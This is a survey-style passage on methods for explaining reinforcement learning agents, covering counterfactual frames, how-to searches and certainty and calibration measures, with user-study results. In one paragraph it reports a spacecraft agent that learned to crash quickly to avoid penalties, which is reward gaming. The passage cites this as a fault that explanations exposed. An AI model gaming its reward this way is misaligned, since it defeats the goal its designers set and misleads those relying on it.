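Some programs show the user what each choice would have led to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which makes a video of the agent's actual path and an alternative side by side. To create the alternative, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets the policy continue for a few steps. The video shows the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from the agent. COViz chooses which moments to show by comparing the agent's value estimates for the last states of the two paths.

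Amitai and colleagues trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes of each agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, each of whom saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw three kinds.

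| Explanation | Share correct, study 1 | Share correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining the video with the reward bars did significantly better than using either alone. This makes sense because the video shows what would happen and the bars show how much the agent values it. Even so, 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last, and some found it confusing.

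It is less clear how much either method helps alone. Amitai and colleagues report that each did better than random guessing, but their sample question has only two answers, so guessing should have been right about half the time.

COViz also changes only one action. When Amitai and colleagues chose scenes by the gap between action values, the agents tended to return to their original course immediately, so the original and altered paths looked almost identical. Choosing scenes by comparing the states at the end of the two paths gave more informative ones. Amitai and colleagues suggest that future versions could force a sequence of actions.

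Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, let the user specify such a sequence and describe the comparison in words. While the agent trains, the program also trains an *influence predictor* for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The predictor learns from the agent's experience, with the target

U꜀(s,a) = |r꜀| + γ max U꜀(s′,a′)

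where r꜀ is the reward from source *c* and the maximum is over the next actions. To answer a why-not question, the program simulates the agent's path and the user's path, averages each predictor along both and reports the differences. A typical answer is that the user's path passes through a region influenced by dangerous obstacles, and that the agent's path "feels safer".

"Feels" is misleading here because the formula treats penalties as positive and takes the maximum. The predictor for stairs therefore rates each action as if the agent were trying to reach the stairs. A high value means that the danger is close, not that the agent would probably fall.

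In the user study, 81 people guessed whether an agent would go up or down in three small grids. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but the participants did not know which. The researchers assigned the dangerous shape after the first guess so that everyone started with a wrong answer. Each group then saw a different explanation and made two more guesses.

| Explanation | Both later guesses correct |
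|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% |
| Average action values of the two paths | 67% |
| Map of action values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant, with about 20 people in each group. The experiential explanations also named the dangerous shape, which was the information people needed for their next guess. The study therefore shows that naming the cause of a penalty helps, but it does not separate this benefit from that of comparing two paths.

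Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked faithfulness by using the predictors to guess the agent's actions. The guesses were correct 72 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent where at least one influence was strong. An explanation could therefore still cite influences that point to the wrong action.

### Hard cases

Some why-not questions have no satisfying answer because the two actions are nearly tied. If the penalty for a slip were 10.5, Short at wet/10 would have a value of 3.9, just below Long's 4. The minimal sufficient explanation would include slips and delivery, as it did for a penalty of 15, without showing how close the two values were.

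The robot's estimates might not be accurate enough to show which option is better. With an estimate of 3.9 for Short and a step size of 0.1, one more delivery would raise the estimate to 4.31 and make the robot prefer Short. Training may have stopped before that delivery. An explanation should therefore include the size of the gap between the estimates as well as the reasons for the choice, and make clear when the choice could easily have been different.

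Chance can also come from the policy itself. Suppose a policy takes Long at wet/10 with probability 0.7 and Short with probability 0.3. When it takes Long, nothing in the state or the policy distinguishes that run from one in which it takes Short, so under the Difference Condition there seems to be nothing to cite in explaining why it took Long rather than Short. Some philosophers accept that chance events have explanations but deny that anyone can explain why one happened rather than another. *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (Hitchcock, 1999) argues that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events must also accept explanations of why one happened rather than another.

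Hitchcock's view has some merit, because the risk of slipping helps explain why the robot was more likely to choose Long. But the risk would have been the same if the robot had taken Short. The most honest answer is to give both probabilities, explain why Long's is higher, and say that chance determined which one the robot took. Computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed calculation, so an engineer could find the number that led to Long, but few people who ask the question would want to know it.

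Sometimes the agent cannot perform the foil. If someone asks why the robot did not take the lift, there is no action value to compare, because the robot's only actions are Short and Long. Similarly, when a user points out to Miller's arthropod program that an octopus can also have eight legs, the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. In both cases the reason is the system's design, which an explainer that compared only the available actions would miss.

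This differs from asking "Why not Long?" at wet/4, where the robot can choose Long but its battery will run out. The usual comparison still works there, since Long is worth −4 and Short 0. Alabdulkarim and colleagues mention a method by Sreedharan and others whose explanations can include both an action's cost and its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it.

Why-not questions are hardest to answer when the foil is better than the fact. Miller distinguishes an explanation of a decision from a *justification*, which shows that the decision was good and need not describe how the system made it. A policy's mistake can therefore be explained even though it can't be justified. For example, after new wheels cut the robot's risk of slipping to 5 per cent, it still takes Long at wet/10, although Short is now worth 6.

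| Long minus Short | Steps | Delivery | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values learned with the old wheels | −4 | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| Values with the new wheels | −4 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −2 |

"Long avoids slips" is true in both rows, so a program that lists only the advantages of the chosen action would make the mistake of choosing Long sound sensible. The true answer to "Why not Short?" is that the robot learned to choose Long when slips were more common, and Short would now be better.

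An explainer that relies only on the agent's own action values cannot show that a rejected action would have been better, because the agent chooses the action with the highest value. That would require an accurate environment model or results from real runs. A person can still use the agent's values to spot an error, if they recognise a bad reason for the choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that one of their spacecraft agents, an HRA agent with separately trained components, preferred to leave its engines off shortly before a crash. The reward differences showed that this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The agent had learned to crash quickly to escape the penalties.

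Krarup and colleagues allow for a user who becomes convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner produces. A user who asks the robot with new wheels why it did not take Short would be right to think so.

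## How-to explanations

"How do I get the robot to take Short?" can be a request for a general rule or for help in a particular situation. An engineer writing the robot's manual wants the rule that the robot takes Short when the floor is dry or its charge is below 6. Someone standing next to the robot when the floor is wet and its charge is 10 wants to know what to change now, which is either to dry the floor or to run the charge down below 6.

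Both changes would produce Short, but only one is good advice. The table shows the robot's expected reward after each change, not counting the effort of making the change.

| State | Features changed from wet/10 | Action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet/10 | 0 | Long | 4 |
| dry/10 | 1 | Short | 8 |
| wet/4 | 1 | Short | 0 |
| dry/4 | 2 | Short | 8 |

Draining the battery makes the policy choose the action the person named, but it makes the delivery worse on average. The person probably wanted the parcel sooner and guessed that Short would achieve this. An explainer that uses only the policy's actions can't distinguish the good advice from the bad, because wet/4 and dry/10 both lead to Short and each differs from the present state in one feature.

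### When the policy takes an action

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, automated explanations of the conditions under which a robot's policy takes a given action, for people who work alongside robots. A designer first supplies a list of yes-or-no conditions, with an English phrase for each. The program collects the states in which the policy takes the action, describes each state by the conditions that hold there, and reduces these descriptions to a short logical formula.

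The delivery robot takes Short in three of the four combinations of "the floor is dry" and "the battery is low": dry and low, dry and not low, and not dry but low. The first two differ only in the battery, so the robot takes Short on a dry floor whether or not the battery is low. The first and third differ only in the floor, so it takes Short with a low battery whether or not the floor is dry. The three cases therefore simplify to "the floor is dry or the battery is low", which is true in exactly those cases.

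The method needs only states and actions. Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on hand-written controllers and on reinforcement learning policies, including neural networks. We can also use a short formula to answer the particular question, by comparing the current state with each alternative in the formula and finding the one with the fewest unmet conditions.

The formula can be wrong about states missing from the collection it was built from. If nobody has sent the robot out at wet/4, the program finds Short only on dry floors and reduces its answer to "the floor is dry". That fits every recorded run, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect Long at wet/4. Formulas can also get long, since twenty yes-or-no conditions allow about a million combinations. Some students in the PolicyExplainer study gave up on the text this method produced.

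### The nearest state with a different action

For the particular question, most methods look for the counterfactual state closest to the current one:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

Here s is the current state, a′ is the action the asker wants, π(s′) is the action the policy takes in s′, and d measures the distance between two states. The robot has so few states that we can check them all. Larger problems need a search. In both cases, someone has to choose d.

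The choice of d can decide the answer. If d counts the features that differ, dry/10 and wet/4 tie. If d adds up the numerical differences, with 1 for a wet floor and 0 for a dry one, drying the floor is a change of 1 and draining the battery is a change of 6, so the advice is to dry the floor. But if the designer records the charge as a fraction of a 100-step battery, draining it is a change of 0.06, so the advice is to drain the battery. None of these distances measures the effort of mopping a floor.

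Most of the search methods come from work on classifiers. Gajcin and Dusparic describe growing spheres, which tries random inputs in a widening region around the original until one changes the output. It then resets the altered features one at a time, starting with the smallest change, to keep the changes few. Another method, DICE, returns several different answers and lets users mark features that cannot change. A cleaner with a mop could mark the robot's charge as fixed, which leaves dry/10 as the only answer.

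### Drawing the altered state

In an image, the smallest change that alters an action may be a scatter of pixels too faint to see. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore measured distance inside the agent's network. Just before it calculates the action probabilities, the network of their Atari agent summarises the game in 256 numbers. Olson and colleagues trained a second network to compress these into 128 numbers, arranged so that small movements are more likely to correspond to realistic situations. They then searched for the point z that minimises

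‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

where z₀ is the compressed version of the current state and π(z, a′) is the probability of the desired action at z. The first term keeps z close to z₀, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely.

A further network, the generator, draws the new frame from the action probabilities at z and a separate code for the original frame. The code alone is enough to redraw the original frame, so the generator would otherwise ignore the probabilities and do that. Olson and colleagues prevented this by training the code to contain as little information as possible about the agent's action. In one result from Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, an alien disappears and the agent's action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

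Thirty people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Some generated frames had obvious errors, such as two submarines in a game that only ever shows one. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man frame from this method in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing, so it is unclear what "move left" would mean in that frame.

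The pictures were still useful for finding a fault. Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which was faulty, then studied 20 explanations and answered again. Half the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw real frames, which the program picked by searching 25 million recorded frames for the nearest ones in which the agent acted differently.

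| Explanation | Correct after the videos | Correct after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% |

In the first group, 60 per cent also worked out what the faulty agent could not see, which none of them had managed from the videos. The drop in the second group could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly didn't help. Even among 25 million real frames, the nearest one often differed in many ways, for example by having far more aliens. The generated frames were slightly inaccurate, but they were more informative because they showed smaller changes. The comparison slightly favours the generated frames, because Olson and colleagues adjusted the generator to make the changes for the faulty agent easier to see.

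The formula also does not guarantee that the agent would take the desired action if it were shown the finished picture, because the search looks for that action at the point z, not in the picture itself. The agent also sees four successive frames at a time, while the generator draws only one, and a single frame cannot show which way anything is moving.

A later program, GANterfactual-RL (2023), does not need access to the agent's network. It sorts recorded states by the action the agent took in them and learns to translate a state from one group into another while changing little else. Such methods are still rare, and Saulières found only five that explain a policy with counterfactual states.

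### Near in features, out of reach

An agent moves between states by acting, so it may be unable to reach a state that looks similar to its current one. Suppose the delivery robot had a third action, waiting until the floor dries. Waiting takes the same time, incurs the same penalty and uses the same charge as 6 steps. From wet/10, the robot could then reach dry/4 in one action, even though both features differ. It could never reach dry/10, which differs only in the floor, because none of its actions recharges the battery.

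Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a farmer who asks why a program predicts a poor tomato harvest. "It would be higher if you had planted beans" changes a single feature, but it means going back to the start of the season. "It would be higher if you had watered more yesterday" is more informative. Gajcin proposes five requirements for a counterfactual state in reinforcement learning:

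- **Validity:** the desired outcome occurs there. For a how-to question about an action, the policy takes that action.
- **Reachability:** a sequence of actions leads there from the current state or from an earlier one.
- **Recency:** the sequence is short.
- **Plausibility:** the policy being explained could plausibly follow that sequence.
- **Certainty of outcome:** the sequence leads there reliably, despite chance events.

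If the floor always dries, dry/4 meets four of these requirements. It fails the plausibility requirement because the policy never waits at wet/10, where waiting and then taking Short is worth −6 + 8 = 2, less than the 4 for Long.

Whether that failure matters depends on what the asker wants. Gajcin separates explaining a policy from correcting it. If a self-driving car crashes, "the crash would not have happened at a lower speed" may be sound advice, but it does not explain why the car was going so fast. Gajcin leaves out such advice, considering it unrepresentative of the policy because it calls for actions the policy would not choose. That is reasonable for why questions, but someone who asks how to get a different action wants something that would not happen by itself. Plausibility under the policy seems the wrong test for this person, because it would rule out waiting even if they could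 order the robot to wait.

Drying the floor with a mop is a different case because it is not one of the robot's actions. Gajcin does allow changes that come from outside the agent. For example, a watering program could explain that it would have advised less water if the temperature had been different. But Gajcin treats such changes as chance events and assumes that users have no control over the agent's state, although a person can change that state by mopping the floor.

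The requirements apply to the past as well as the future. A *forward* counterfactual starts from the current state ("if the robot waits, it will take Short"), and a *backward* one starts from an earlier state ("if it had waited this morning, it would have taken Short"). Only a forward counterfactual can serve as instructions, but a backward one may help someone avoid the same situation later.

### Searching through sequences of actions

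*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) had already built several of these ideas into a search. The program grows a tree of action sequences from the current state and tests them in a simulator. It scores each sequence on its length, how unlikely the policy is to choose it, and how often it fails to lead to the desired action. The program returns the best-scoring state in which the policy takes that action, and it can show the user the sequence that leads there.

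The last part of the score counts how often the desired action follows, so it can miss the risk of taking that action. Suppose the floor dries during the wait only 70 per cent of the time. The robot then ends up at dry/4 or wet/4, and takes Short in both. RACCER would rate waiting as perfectly certain, even though in three cases out of ten the robot would set off across a wet floor with a one-in-five chance of slipping.

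Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back in its way. The states from GANterfactual-RL scored 0.98 for closeness in features, where 1 means identical, but also 0.98 for reachability, where 1 is the worst score and means that a search of up to 20 actions never found the state. Almost all of these states were therefore out of reach, and the agent took the desired action in only 58 per cent of them.

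RACCER did much better on reachability, which was inevitable because it considers only states that it has reached. This restriction also means that it sometimes has no answer. In the grid world, it found none for 123 of 500 questions, although 80 of those concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take. "Nothing you could do from here would make it do that" can be a correct answer to a how-to question, but a failed search does not prove that it is correct.

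In a user study with 121 participants after exclusions, people who saw RACCER's explanations later predicted 76 per cent of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. They were no better than the GANterfactual-RL group at choosing which of two agents suited a given preference, such as keeping costs low. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much either program helped.

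The tree search is also slow. Gajcin reports about 44 seconds per explanation in the grid world and about an hour in simulations of a highway and a farm. Two newer versions replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters action sequences and selects the best. RACCER-Advance looks for changes in the future and RACCER-Rewind for changes in the past. Both took about 6 seconds in the grid world and 8 minutes on the highway.

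*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* tested all four programs on the simulated bike-sharing scheme. Each state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations. The researchers picked 100 of the 306 states that came up, favouring those where the best action was much better than the worst. Every program found a counterfactual state for 99 of them.

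| Program | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Over half a day | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER (tree search) | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state is "possible" if it is within physical limits, for example if no station holds more bikes than it has room for. This condition is weaker than Gajcin's plausibility, and the three RACCER programs always meet it because all their states come from the simulator.

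These results are less encouraging for how-to questions than they look. The programs only had to produce a different action, not a particular one, and an action includes the number of bikes to move, so sending nine bikes instead of ten would have counted. The program that changed the fewest features still changed 31 per cent of them, or about 12 out of 38. An operator who asked how to get more bikes sent to one station could do little with a list of 12 changes, several of which might concern the weather. The study did not include any users, so it did not test whether people could follow these explanations.

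### Showing what the agent expected

Most people who deal with a robot can't retrain it, but they can often move things around it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) designed explanations for these people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agent learns an environment model, which they call a world model. They also train a *reverse world model* on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action between them.

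To explain why the agent did not take an action that the user wanted, the program first uses the ordinary model to predict the state that the action should have led to. It then uses the reverse model to generate a picture of what the world should have looked like beforehand. In a hypothetical example, a user learns from such a picture that the colour of a pallet matters to a robot, and changes the pallet.

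In the experiment, agents tried to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes were odd, with ingredients such as lava, so that people could not guess the answer from common sense. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object. Seventy participants watched the agents fail and saw four snapshots of each attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse model. Participants identified the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

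| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| A necessary object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures did not make people slower, and those who saw them reported less mental effort, more satisfaction and more trust. In the first row, the agent had come to rely on an object that the recipe didn't require, and most people missed this even with the pictures. This kind of dependence would also be the hardest to guess from the agent's goal.

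The design made the task fairly easy to solve with pictures. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents to cope with only one kitchen, and the reverse model had learned from the same kitchen, so its pictures tended to show the room before it was altered. Participants could find the cause by comparing two images. This comparison is a good way to diagnose an agent whose surroundings have changed since training, but it is less clear what the pictures would show if a user wanted something the agent had rarely done in training.

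The program also never runs the policy on the generated state to check that it would take the desired action, although this would need only one query. In the delivery robot example, suppose a user wants Short, and the ordinary model predicts a delivery after 2 steps. Short can lead to that result from any of the four states, since it succeeds four times out of five even on a wet floor. If the robot tried Short at wet/10 during training, the reverse model could return wet/10 itself, even though the policy takes Long there.

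Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use these explanations to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. Their participants had to say what was wrong with the kitchen, but they did not have to fix it and see whether the agent then made the coffee.

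## Certainty explanations

Every photograph has a correct label, so when a classifier labels one "cat" with a probability of 90 per cent, that number estimates the chance that the label is correct. A policy outputs an action, and no action is labelled as correct. If the policy chooses at random, the probability of an action is only how often the policy takes it.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in which the first action earns the whole reward and the second makes no difference. A perfect policy always gets the first action right and can choose between two options with equal probability at the second, so its action probability can drop to 50 per cent once success is certain. A robot arm can look undecided in the same way while it moves without holding anything, if it learned from people who opened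 and closed the gripper for no reason.

The question of how sure the robot is at wet/10 has four possible meanings. The percentages in the first row assume that the robot chooses partly at random, using a rule explained below.

| What the asker wants to know | Long | Short | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How firmly the policy prefers the action | 98% | 2% | Action probabilities or entropy |
| How well the agent knows the action's value | Depends on its training | Depends on its training | Disagreement among several networks |
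| How much the return varies | Always 4 | 8 or −32 | Learned return distribution |
| How likely a delivery is | 100% | 80% | Learned success probability |

### Preference

The robot's policy always takes Long at wet/10. Suppose it instead used *softmax*, a common rule that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If Q is 4 for Long and 0 for the other action, the robot would take Long 98 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 73 per cent at T = 4, even though the floor, the risk of a slip and the robot's experience are the same in both cases. Dividing every reward by 4 while keeping T at 1 would have the same effect as raising T to 4.

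*Entropy* condenses the action probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The policy's entropy is 0 if it always takes the same action and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two actions. For the robot, the entropy is 0.13 at T = 1 and 0.84 at T = 4. High entropy can mean that the agent has learned little or that several actions are equally good.

Softmax depends only on the gap between the action values. That gap is 4 at wet/10, dry/10 and wet/4, so at T = 1 the robot would show 98 per cent certainty in its preferred action in all three states. That action always leads to a delivery in the first two states, but in wet/4 it ends in a slip one time in five.

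Action probabilities are no safer in unfamiliar states. For a charge of 7, which never occurs in training, a network could favour either route by 99 to 1. (If the probabilities come from a surrogate, they describe the surrogate's preference and not the policy's.)

### Knowledge of the values

To estimate how well an agent knows its action values, researchers train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and measure how far their answers differ. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each network's list of action values as one sample from the range of plausible values. The usual measure of disagreement is the variance:

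σ² = (1/N) Σ (Qₖ − Q̄)²

Here Qₖ is the value from network *k*, Q̄ is the average and N is the number of networks. Suppose five networks give Short at wet/10 values of −6, −2, 0, 3 and 5, and all five give Long a value of 4. The averages are still 0 and 4, so a policy based on them selects Long by the same margin as before. But the standard deviation for Short is 3.8, and one of the five networks rates Short above Long. More training runs should shrink this spread, but they would not change the chance of slipping on the wet floor.

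A standard deviation of 3.8 is large compared with a gap of 4 but would be negligible if the values were in the thousands, so *UNIQ* (2026) rescales disagreement for each task before using it.

The method works best when disagreement shows where the agent has little data. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), peaks in disagreement among learned environment models coincided with sharp drops in action value, and the policy learned to avoid those regions. This is partly by design, because the policy is trained against the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts.

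Networks trained on little data can still agree. A robot that has tried Short on a wet floor three times has a 51 per cent chance of never having slipped. If it never slipped, every network trained on those three deliveries would learn a value near 8. Giving each network a different random selection of the runs would not help, because none of the runs contains a slip.

Ensembles can also miss a change in the environment. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict the next state, rather than action values, when a simulated robot pushes a block. They then changed the simulation without retraining the networks and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change.

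| Change | Error in the predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |

Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any physical change did. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of runs on the slippery floor.

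Khan and Šiljak attributed this to the networks making little use of motion. When they removed all signs of motion by replacing the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, the predictions hardly got worse. The training data had only one level of friction, so information about how the block slid would have done little to improve predictions during training. A more varied ensemble would probably not help if all its members still made little use of motion. The study covers one task and used a small, briefly trained ensemble. Under normal conditions, the networks still ranked errors fairly well one step ahead (a correlation of 0.56), but the correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead.

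The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose someone polishes the floors, so that the robot now slips half the time when they are wet. Short on a wet floor is then worth −2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −12. As with the new wheels, nothing the robot senses has changed, so well-trained networks would still all estimate Short's value as near 0. At wet/4 the robot would keep taking Short, although Long is worth −4.

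Facts the agent cannot observe cause similar trouble. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that an ensemble for a self-driving car may show no disagreement about hidden vehicles if everything in view behaves simply.

In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the gap between the predicted and the actual next observation did respond to the slippery floor, where it doubled. The gap can be measured only after the robot has acted, which is too late to prevent a first slip but may be early enough to prevent a second.

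### Variation in the outcome

An action value is an average return, while *distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns. A common version learns *quantiles*, the values below which given shares of the returns fall. For Short on a wet floor, the 10 per cent quantile is −32 and the median is 8. For Long at wet/10, every quantile is 4. Unlike disagreement, this variation remains no matter how long the robot trains.

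*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) measures both kinds of uncertainty together, using an ensemble in which each member learns a return distribution. Differences between the members' quantiles measure lack of knowledge, and the spread of their averaged distribution measures chance. Both measures would be near zero for the robot that has made only three deliveries, since its distribution for Short would be a single spike at 8.

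Held-out runs can show whether a learned distribution is wide enough. *Conformal prediction* measures how far the returns of these runs fell from the predicted value, then sets an interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of the returns. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends this to tasks without a fixed end by adding draws from the learned distribution to the rewards observed so far. It also reweights the runs to account for differences between the policy that produced them and the one under study.

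For simplicity, the interval extends equally far above and below the prediction, which would suit the robot badly. The predicted value of Short on a wet floor is 0, but the return is always either 8 or −32. An interval that covers 90 per cent of runs must therefore reach from −32 to 32, although the robot can never earn more than 8. Listing the two outcomes with their probabilities would be shorter and more informative.

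### The chance of success

Most people waiting for a parcel would rather know the chance of a delivery than the spread of the returns. Of the three methods that Cruz and colleagues compared, the one that learns a second table alongside the action values uses this update:

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) + α [φ + P(s′,a′) − P(s,a)]

Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action. The result is a probability because nothing is discounted. After the robot's first two runs with Short, the table would give the same 9 per cent chance of a delivery as the belief map. This figure mostly reflects how little the robot has practised.

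Training history also distorted the simple record of successes in the robot navigation task. Two routes to the goal were mirror images of each other, but after 50 training runs the recorded chance of success was 70 per cent for one and 48 per cent for the other, because the robots had explored the first more. The figures were similar after 300 runs. The record can also underestimate the finished policy's chance of success, because it counts every run since training began, including those in which the robot was still leaving by the wrong door. The other two methods typically differed from this record by 7 to 13 percentage points.

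The result also depends on what counts as success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues count a run as successful if its return reaches a chosen threshold. Long at wet/10 always succeeds with a threshold of 1 and never with a threshold of 5, while Short succeeds 80 per cent of the time with either.

### Calibration

A confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the robot succeeds. For example, 80 per cent of runs with a stated confidence of 80 per cent should succeed. To check this, researchers group runs with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

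A calibrated confidence can still be useless. If the robot's four states are equally common, it delivers 95 per cent of its parcels, so a display that always showed 95 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but would not warn anyone about wet/4. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), penalises both poor calibration and confidences that don't distinguish risky states from safe ones. Lower scores are better. The table compares three displays for a robot that always takes its best action.

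| Confidence shown | wet/10 | dry/10 | wet/4 | dry/4 | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of delivery | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0 | 0.040 |
| Overall success rate | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.048 |
| Softmax probability at T = 4 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 95% | 16 points | 0.078 |

Even the best display scores above 0, because nobody can predict which runs at wet/4 will end in a slip.

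Recent work has tested calibration mainly on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, but they raise the same question about action probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) used the average probability of the chosen movements as the confidence that the robot would complete the task. In simulation, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. A model can still assign a high probability to the next movement after the robot has already ruined the task. Rewording the instruction in 20 ways and averaging the resulting confidences cut the calibration error of one model by up to about 40 per cent.

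Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found raw action probabilities much less useful. They tested five combinations of model and benchmark on tasks not used to train their success predictors. The running average of entropy ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 44 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.43, all worse than the 0.25 obtained by always giving a confidence of 50 per cent.

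They then trained a network on the sequence of action probabilities from each run, labelled as a success or failure. The network ranked runs correctly 57 to 83 per cent of the time, with Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.23. The probabilities contained information about success, but interpreting it required labelled outcomes. Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the outcome. Cruz's second table uses the same idea. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score is a value function whose reward is success.

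*CalVLA* (2026) instead retrains the policy so that its own action probabilities separate successes from failures. This removes the need for a second network, but it can change how the robot behaves.

Some robot policies produce continuous movements and have no action probabilities. For these policies, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) measures how familiar a situation is from the policy's internal activity. It assigns a random string of +1s and −1s to every step of the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the strings. The network can memorise the string for a situation that occurs only once, but if a situation occurs many times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. A second step uses labelled successes and failures to convert this score into a probability.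 The method assumes that familiar situations tend to end well, which could be false if, for example, a floor has been newly polished but looks the same as before.

### Actions the policy never takes

All these checks use the outcomes of actions the robot took. At wet/10 it always takes Long, so the 80 per cent for Short stays untested however many parcels it delivers. Someone could order it to take Short in 100 test runs. That would estimate the figure to within about 8 percentage points, but the robot would slip around 20 times.

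Runs from an earlier policy are easier to obtain, and van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check predicted values with them. They weight each run by the probability of its action under the policy being checked, divided by the probability of that action under the policy that produced the run. If an earlier robot took Short in half its runs from wet/10, each of those runs counts double when we check a policy that always takes Short. If it took Short in 1 per cent of them, each counts 100 times, and a single slip can change the result greatly. If it never took Short, we cannot use its runs to check the predicted value at wet/10. Van der Laan and Kallus combine the weights with a model of what each action leads to, and the combined estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is right.

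Their test groups states by predicted value and checks that the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state, discounted if necessary, matches the prediction on average. They stress that a predictor can pass without being accurate. Suppose a predictor gives a value of 4 to both dry/10 and wet/4, whose true values are 8 and 0. If the two states are equally common, the predictor passes because the true values average 4. Adjusting the scale later could not separate the states, since the predictor gives both the same number.

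### Showing certainty to people

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked people online to rate robots' answers to questions such as why a robot had moved east. Some answers gave an action value of −0.411, and others a 65.6 per cent chance of reaching the goal. The analysis covered 183 people, who rated the answers' usefulness from 0 to 10.

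| Experience of machine learning | Action values | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

People with little experience rated the percentages slightly higher when the answer also gave the figure for another action, as in "100 per cent by Long and 80 per cent by Short".

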